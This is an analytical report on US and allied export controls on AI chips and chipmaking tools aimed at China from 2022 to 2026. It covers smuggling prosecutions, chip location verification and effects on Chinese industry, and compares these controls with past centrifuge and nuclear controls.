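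### From machine parts to an AI chip

An AI chip performs the enormous number of multiplications needed to train or run an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones but owns no chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes them, many at a time, on silicon discs called wafers. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. A 7-nanometre process can make useful AI chips, while a 28-nanometre process is ordinary technology.

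A fast chip wastes time if it has to wait for data, so manufacturers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it. Advanced packaging joins the two with thousands of very short connections.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips, but in more steps. Other machines deposit thin films, etch them away and inspect the result. Very few firms can make some of the parts in these machines, such as the mirrors that the German company Zeiss supplies for EUV machines.

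| Step | Main firms outside China | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei |
| Making the chips | TSMC | SMIC, Huali (part of Hua Hong) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET |
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC, Piotech |
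| Parts for those machines | Zeiss (mirrors), Trumpf (lasers) | None that matches the best Western optics |

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking goods. A year later the bureau tightened the chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and the controls on chipmaking machines in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). US allies added their own controls. The Dutch government bars ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China and requires licences for its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, and Japan has required licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce's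 *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment* reported that the package also covered 24 types of machine, three software tools and some 140 newly listed organisations. The United States also used its control of a small part to claim authority over many machines made abroad. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a foreign machine can fall under American rules if it contains a single chip of American origin, and that exporters should presume every machine does. The rule exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, so it mainly affected exports from places such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

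The outgoing Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The other rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), remained in place. It requires factories that make or package advanced chips to presume that a chip is for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise, for example by showing that an approved company designed it.

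Policy on sales of weaker chips changed repeatedly. The US government restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and cleared it again that summer. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

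The January rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The rule also limits memory speed and requires an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. A company may send China at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships to customers in the United States, so the limit rises with US sales.

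The newest official statement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November. The rule requires a licence for chips that exporters know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that this equals about 750 H200s. The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

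### Controls on chipmaking machines and their parts

Controls on machines changed much less. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written in mid-2026, found no substantive update since December 2024. But in April, the Commerce Department sent letters to several American toolmakers halting shipments of tools and other materials to two Hua Hong plants, according to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who helped develop the controls as an official, told reporters the letters would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

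Controls on parts matter because a Chinese toolmaker could otherwise import components and assemble a machine it is barred from buying. In February 2026 senior members of Congress asked for countrywide controls on "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). By that definition, a part should come off the list once a Chinese firm can make it, so officials would need to keep track of what Chinese firms can make.

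The main proposal, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), names Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC and Naura alongside the chipmakers. A later text from the US House of Representatives (2026) calls for allies to align their controls on both equipment and components, and would have the government identify chokepoint machines within 90 days, then annually for five years. The Senate version would give allies 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to adopt comparable controls before the United States itself restricted their companies' equipment.

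The Dutch government wants to stop the US bill that would restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's chief financial officer argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. He may be right, but ASML has a financial interest in opposing the restrictions because it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China.

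Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. None of the three was yet law. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

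### Smuggling and prosecutions

The most specific figures on smuggling come from prosecutors' cases. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people, including the co-founder of the American company Super Micro, over Nvidia chips in the company's servers. According to The Next Web, he allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through Southeast Asia. That would be 50,000 to 83,000 chips if each cost $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server. The $2.5 billion figure is an allegation, and prosecutors have a reason to make a case look large.

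An earlier indictment, in November 2025, concerned chips allegedly sent through Thailand and Malaysia. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* carries a press release for the Act in which the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited both cases. More prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better enforcement, so we can't tell from the number of cases whether smuggling is rising or falling.

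According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. The total is at least $800 million, over an unstated period. Rounds sponsored the bill, which would pay informers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, so evidence of a large problem helps his case. Yet his minimum is less than a third of the value alleged in the Super Micro case alone.

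Import statistics could supply only a poor upper limit on smuggling. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, well above what their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many others stayed in data centres where Chinese companies rented them, and treating all the excess imports as smuggling would count those too. The evidence therefore supports a total of at least $2.5 billion if the Super Micro charges are true, but no firm maximum.

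### Chips that China could buy or rent

By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, with a limit of 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had reportedly held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Reuters later reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big internet companies had reportedly each obtained about 10,000. If both reports are right, the limit of 75,000 must apply to each company, since that would let the ten buy 750,000 in total.

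Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. This is the most reliable number in the dispute, because a listed company faces penalties for misstating its revenue. It fits the deliveries better than the stockpile in Hong Kong. Ten companies with 10,000 chips each would have paid about $24,000 a chip, which is plausible, but 600,000 chips would have sold for only $4,000 each. Most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore be unsold or counted in another quarter's sales, unless Reuters's anonymous sources overstated the number.

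In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, and Nvidia stood to gain from the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, had defended the H200 policy as a way to strengthen American technology, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

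Renting gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could import. The bureau had advised that providing computing power did not count as an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now maintains that its October 2023 rule already prohibited renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Whether renting a chip counts as evasion or lawful trade therefore depends on a disputed reading of the rules, and anyone estimating leakage has to state which reading they use.

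### Checking where a chip is

A licence records where a chip is supposed to go. Governments have mostly used the buyer's paperwork and occasional visits to check whether it stayed there.

One technical alternative is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a trusted server. The server sends a question that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away along the cable. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. The test also cannot identify a customer who uses the chip remotely from another country.

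The Chip Security Act might not require anything so elaborate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Its supporters said it would require location verification, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill did not oblige companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, and that existing business practices could satisfy it. The version cleared for the defence bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. An inventory system can be no more reliable than a customer's own list, depending on who checks it.

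Nvidia and other companies had warned that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. At the end of November 2026, with the bill close to passing, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for American audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that the software would work against an operator trying to fake a chip's location. A smuggler who buys through a front company could also leave the software off, and the missing reports would then be the only warning.

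### Stockpiling

Buyers who expect a restriction can stock up before it starts. Members of Congress said in their February letter that China had accelerated its imports of foreign equipment critical to advanced chips. They wanted tighter controls and had an interest in making the matter seem urgent, but one would expect any sensible buyer to do what they described. Some American machines reached China through Southeast Asia, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

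China's share of ASML's sales is not enough to show whether Chinese customers have stockpiled its machines. That share was 29.1 percent in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Chinese customers might have bought early and now need less. But the AI boom has also raised demand for ASML's machines elsewhere, which could lower China's share even if its purchases held steady. If ASML's total sales grew by about 45 percent, a 20 percent share would be worth as much as China's 2025 purchases.

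The form of a control affects how much buyers can stockpile. The letters about Hua Hong told toolmakers to stop shipping, with no public warning beforehand. The MATCH Act gives allies up to 240 days after it becomes law, and Chinese buyers have known about it since April. Controls on servicing partly offset stockpiling, since a machine bought early still needs spare parts, software updates and engineers. American toolmakers are already barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so, according to ChinaTalk.

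### Effects on Chinese chipmaking

There is a fairly strong case that controls slowed China's production of the most advanced chips. In March 2026 Reuters reported that SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make chips at 7 nanometres, a process that TSMC had used for mass production since 2018. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours controls, says that Chinese manufacturers have struggled to produce advanced chips at scale, partly because of American restrictions on equipment. *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026), from Electronics360, a trade publication with less at stake, also finds that the lack of EUV machines constrains advanced production.

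The lithography controls are the most likely cause of the delay, because ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and has never delivered one to China. But Chinese manufacturers also had to learn to run a difficult process, which would have slowed them anyway. A good estimate of the delay would compare their output with the schedules they had before October 2022. Figures for advanced wafers per month before and after that date would settle much of the argument, but Chinese companies have good reason to keep them secret.

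Chinese chipmakers kept making some progress under the controls. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre process with help from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker backed by Huawei, and planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month. House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without foreign tools China "can't make their own chips". That is an overstatement if he meant chips in general, and the sources' account suggests that a second Chinese company was close to making fairly advanced ones.

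In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, although China still had trouble reproducing the precision optics. Going from one prototype to printing wafers reliably every day takes much more work, as does going from a working centrifuge to an enrichment plant.

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. Naura's revenue rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in just the first nine months of 2025, and Piotech's 2025 revenue was about 13 times its 2020 level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. Nikkei compiled the figures from the companies' accounts. They do not prove that controls caused the growth, because the comparison starts nearly two years before the first rule, Beijing was already supporting the industry, and revenue includes machines for ordinary chips. Still, the controls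 gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy machines that they might otherwise have considered inferior.

Less is publicly known about memory production. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have expanded their factories for several years, but most of that capacity is for ordinary memory, so nobody outside the companies can tell from the expansion how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory China can make. The supply of those stacks could limit how many AI chips Huawei can finish, however many SMIC produces.

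### Effects on Chinese AI

Slower chipmaking in China may not slow AI development there, because a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, buy smuggled ones or use those it had imported before the rules. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. If so, DeepSeek depended on American chips, as supporters of controls say, but the controls failed to stop it from using them.

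Chinese companies seem to be short of computing power. Several bought H200s as soon as they could, and Reuters reported growing demand. This is reasonable evidence that restrictions raised costs, since companies that could buy freely would have little reason to pay smugglers or rent abroad. It is harder to establish whether the higher costs led to worse or later AI models. A gap between Chinese and American models could also come from differences in money, data or research, and a small gap could mean Chinese engineers had found ways to manage with fewer chips.

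Since 2026 Beijing's own decisions have further complicated the question. If 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, they would provide about 800 times the computing power at which the November rental rule applies. China's government apparently preferred to go without them for now so that its companies would buy Chinese chips, and it reportedly also feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. American controls may have prompted that policy by showing the risk of depending on American chips, but they did not keep these chips out of China.

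The two effects will probably become more closely linked. If the United States enforces the November rule and Beijing keeps restricting imports, Chinese developers will depend more on the chips that SMIC, Huali and CXMT can make. Limits on lithography machines did little to hold back Chinese AI while developers could rent computing power abroad, but they could hold it back much more under those conditions.

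## What the centrifuge comparison supports for AI hardware

The record of centrifuge controls can help predict what chip controls will do only where both depend on the same conditions. The argument for controlling an input, whether a rotor or a chip, has five premises: the programme needs the input, few suppliers can make it, the buyer cannot replace it at a bearable cost, officials can tell it from ordinary civil goods, and the supplier governments agree to control it.

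Export controls can stop a programme only if all five conditions hold, but they can delay one with fewer, because a buyer who can replace the controlled input may still lose time doing so. An order can also reveal a programme even when there are many suppliers, as long as somebody recognises the order and reports it.

| Premise | Centrifuge parts | AI chips and chipmaking inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The programme needs it | True of rotors, false of maraging steel and bellows | True of training the most advanced models, much less true of running a model that somebody has released |
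| Few can make it | Weak: 6 to 59 makers for each dual-use item | Strong: one maker of EUV machines, three main makers of high-bandwidth memory |
| The buyer cannot replace it | False for Iran in the long run | Partly true so far: China makes some AI chips but has only a prototype EUV machine |
| Officials can recognise it | True of rotors, often false of metals and magnets | True of the chips, false of what they are used for |
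| Suppliers agree | 48 governments by consensus, with China outside until 2004 | A few governments, with separate rules and open disputes |

The clearest difference is the number of manufacturers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites a range of 6 to 59 manufacturers for goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, and notes that some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

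Replacement is harder to judge, because better methods can partly replace hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that adapted algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Two analysts quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* are more cautious. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project said that efficiency and computing power "aren't substitutes at the frontier", where a developer needs both. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security said that the most advanced models need ever more computing power, while any given level of capability needs less and less. If so, controls can keep a country from taking the lead for longer than they can keep it from matching the capabilities the leaders had a few years earlier.

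Officials can measure a chip's performance, so they have less trouble classifying it than the Dutch had with VDT's steel tubes. But the same chip can run a shop's chatbot or a weapons laboratory's simulations, whereas a finished centrifuge rotor has hardly any use except enrichment. Chip controls therefore restrict much more civil trade, which makes it harder for suppliers to agree on them.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) had this problem. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members that controlled re-exports. In the early 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviet Union restricted machine tools that helped to make its submarines quieter. *Hard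 Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, finds that the list of restricted goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect.

CoCom may still have delayed Soviet progress in electronics. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate that controls on electronics exports to the Soviet Union had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The estimate came from Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, so he was judging his own work. The Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it obtained, and Chinese firms are much better at it.

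### Published arguments for and against the comparison

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They find the nuclear precedent encouraging because governments have tracked uranium for decades with records, serial numbers and inspections. They also point out that chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at borders, and that a trained model can be copied. Enriched uranium can't be copied, but anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can skip the training and run the model on far fewer chips.

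A leaked model contains only what its developer had already achieved, and the recipient still needs many chips to train a better one or to serve millions of users. Export controls on chips therefore protect a lead even after a leak, but they do nothing to prevent misuse of the leaked model.

Some researchers would copy the nuclear bargain as well as the controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting countries that verifiably commit to safe practices buy large numbers of advanced chips, while allies restrict chips and chipmaking inputs for others. The offer is attractive only while countries cannot get good chips elsewhere. Others prefer a chemical precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the view that the Chemical Weapons Convention's focus on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, is a strong analogy.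 But making a weapon uses up its precursors, while a chip, like a centrifuge, can be reused.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear model because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and gains value by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They expect the dominance of today's chip suppliers to be temporary, so controls can only gain time.

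The history of centrifuges weakens their second reason. Pakistan did not need to buy highly enriched uranium because it made its own, with centrifuges built from parts that many firms could supply. The nuclear cartel was therefore looser than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, and the supply of EUV machines is tighter than that of most centrifuge parts. Their third reason is sound, but it also partly supports controls. A weapons programme that finishes two years late still produces a bomb, whereas a chip shortage hampers an AI developer for as long as it lasts. However, suppliers would have to maintain these controls indefinitely, which CoCom's members found hard.

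In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. She answers the critics by arguing that an analogy can supply concepts, warn of policies that will fail and widen the range of options even when the two technologies are not closely alike. Her argument supports using nuclear history to find questions, but it is not enough to support a forecast of how long a control will delay Chinese chipmaking, because a forecast needs the cases to be alike in whatever causes the delay.

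The public argument has been cruder. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to NDTV. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the comparison lunacy and said China already had abundant computing power. Both men run companies with a stake in the policy. Amodei's comparison is flawed because a chip is more like a centrifuge than a bomb.

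### How many machines a programme needs

About 1,600 P1 centrifuges, enough for a small weapons plant, can make material for one bomb a year. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000 chips, and a single advanced model could need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. A smuggler who delivered 1,600 chips would supply only about 6 percent of the number used for GPT-4. Chip controls can therefore tolerate more small leaks than centrifuge controls can, but not leaks of every size. If the charges in the Super Micro case are true, that one scheme moved two to three times as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

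AI chips also become outdated faster than centrifuges. Centrifuges of a 1960s design can still make weapon-grade uranium, so a state that has built enough of them can stop buying parts. An AI developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying newer chips, which gives officials repeated chances to refuse an order or learn from it.

This advantage disappears if governments are worried about a fixed capability, such as a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose that reaching it takes 25,000 chips today and that better methods and hardware halve the number every year. It would take about 3,100 chips after three years and 780 after five. The controls would then have to stop a programme with fewer machines than the centrifuge plant.

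### Data centres are still easy to see

The largest AI sites today are more like K-25, the huge wartime diffusion plant, than a hidden centrifuge hall. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Colossus 2, the biggest site operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is more than 5,000 times the power a small plant of early-1980s centrifuges would draw.

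Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They rely on an image classifier that found every site above that level in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment at a 1,000-chip site looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container and draw about 100 kilowatts, within the range for the small centrifuge plant. Data centres and centrifuge plants become hard to find at similar levels of power, but a 100-kilowatt centrifuge plant can make a bomb's worth of uranium each year, while a 100-kilowatt data centre is far too small to train a leading AI model.

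Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models come to need less computing power, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an AI agreement to fail. Tracking new chips should work for longer, because few companies make them. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites smaller than that, and a state that tries hard may be able to hide a larger one.

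For now, input controls supplement site detection and do not have to replace it. They already matter for smaller users. The American rental rule of November 2026 applies at about 750 H200s, which would draw roughly 0.75 megawatts if each needs as much power as an H100. Satellites could not be relied on to find a site of that size.

Satellites also cannot identify a data centre's customers. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that foreign cloud services supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Centrifuge purchases often revealed who was building a plant but not where it was, whereas a data centre that rents out chips may be visible while its users are unknown.

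### When the technology moves and the list does not

A control list can lag behind the technology, as the first trigger list did with the centrifuge, partly because it is hard to know in advance which process will matter. Acton gives the example of laser enrichment. An American company abandoned the country's own laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2006 General Electric acquired the rights to a different laser process, and its nuclear venture later boasted that a plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. American regulators licensed a plant in 2012. They checked how the company protected its secrets but did not otherwise consider whether the technology would help weapons to spread. By 2016 the company had not decided whether to build the plant.

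Some chip controls specify performance and others specify a process, and a change in technology would affect them differently. Total processing performance measures what a chip can do, so it would still cover an unfamiliar design that performed the same arithmetic. It would fit badly if new hardware did not work through countable operations. Controls on EUV lithography specify a process. If a chipmaker found another way to print equally fine patterns, the controls would apply to a step the chipmaker no longer needed. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that training may spread across many small sites or move to consumer graphics chips, which their proposed controls leave out.

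Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year, and removing items that have become freely available. Broader definitions would need fewer updates, but allies are unlikely to enforce controls as broad as those proposed in a 1976 report. The report called for controlling even widespread commercial use of computers, on the grounds that such use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, that report led American officials in the late 1970s to shift their attention from products to the knowledge needed to make them.

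### Production tools, refusals and counts

Suppliers jointly added the machine tools for making centrifuge parts to their export control list only after Iraq had bought many of them. Governments began controlling chipmaking machines at a much earlier stage of China's progress. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. They suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips, since a smaller factory may be enough in future.

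A buyer can also get around controls on machines by hiring another company's factory, as Khan's network did with SCOPE in Malaysia. Galeev and Sastry write that TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for Huawei. Under the November rule, factories and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them, according to Holland & Knight. This requires the manufacturer to find out who designed the chips it makes, a duty SCOPE's managers did not have.

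Shared refusal notices would be easier to organise for chips than for centrifuge parts, because so few countries make the critical items. If the Netherlands refused to sell a chipmaking machine, Japan could learn of it before the buyer approached Japanese companies. Cloud companies would need the notices too, since a customer who cannot buy chips may try to rent them. Membership in the scheme would have to be limited. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, already exchanges information about exports, but Russia belongs to it and has used the information for intelligence gathering, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

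Tracking chip quantities would require much better records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security's records show how many chips exporters have shipped in total, not how many are at a site now. In March 2026 the Trump administration was considering a simpler process for orders of up to 1,000 chips and stricter conditions for larger ones, according to *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* (Tom's Hardware). Under such a system, 25 orders of 1,000 chips could supply as many chips as GPT-4 needed, and officials would notice only if they linked the buyers.

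The count would also have to be very accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, which is 40 times the number used for GPT-4. Even a 1 percent error in the total would be about 200,000 chips. The same error in a count of Iran's 22,000 centrifuges would be 220 machines, which would have less than a fifth of the small plant's capacity even if all were advanced types.

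Nuclear inspectors have a second check that chip inspectors lack. Acton explains that the uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must equal the amount in its product and waste, so missing material can reveal secret work. Inspectors can't account for data this way, and a chip used last month to train a forbidden model looks the same as one that wasn't.

Spot checks can make up for some of this. Avellar and Grunewald suggest demanding at short notice that a customer return randomly chosen chips. If the customer has diverted 5 percent of its stock, a demand for 50 chips has a 92 percent chance of including at least one it cannot return. Ordinary inspections are easier to cheat. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers put genuine-looking labels and serial numbers on dummy servers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

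### Tampering and trust

Avellar and Grunewald hope that the tools used to enforce export controls could later be used to verify international agreements on AI. Tampering with those tools would put this use at risk. A location check depends on hardware and software that the buyer cannot fully examine and that an intelligence service could use to spy on the buyer or disable the chip. The Chinese government reportedly fears this already.

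Nuclear verification has raised similar suspicions. Iran, for example, suggested that attackers had used the IAEA's cameras at Karaj. Acton describes a Russian complaint that the United States could mislead the IAEA by giving it false intelligence. The agency replied that it uses intelligence it is given only when other sources support it.

The AI proposals would need even more access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous on-site checks on how chips are used. If the checks could not give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off. A country that had found a deliberate fault in imported hardware would have good reason to refuse equipment that let outsiders monitor its chips.

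Some methods depend less on trusting the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten list cameras, meters for power and network traffic outside the chip, and repeating a declared computation to see whether the results match. Both sides could examine the cameras and meters before installing them, which is much easier than searching a chip with billions of transistors for a hidden fault.
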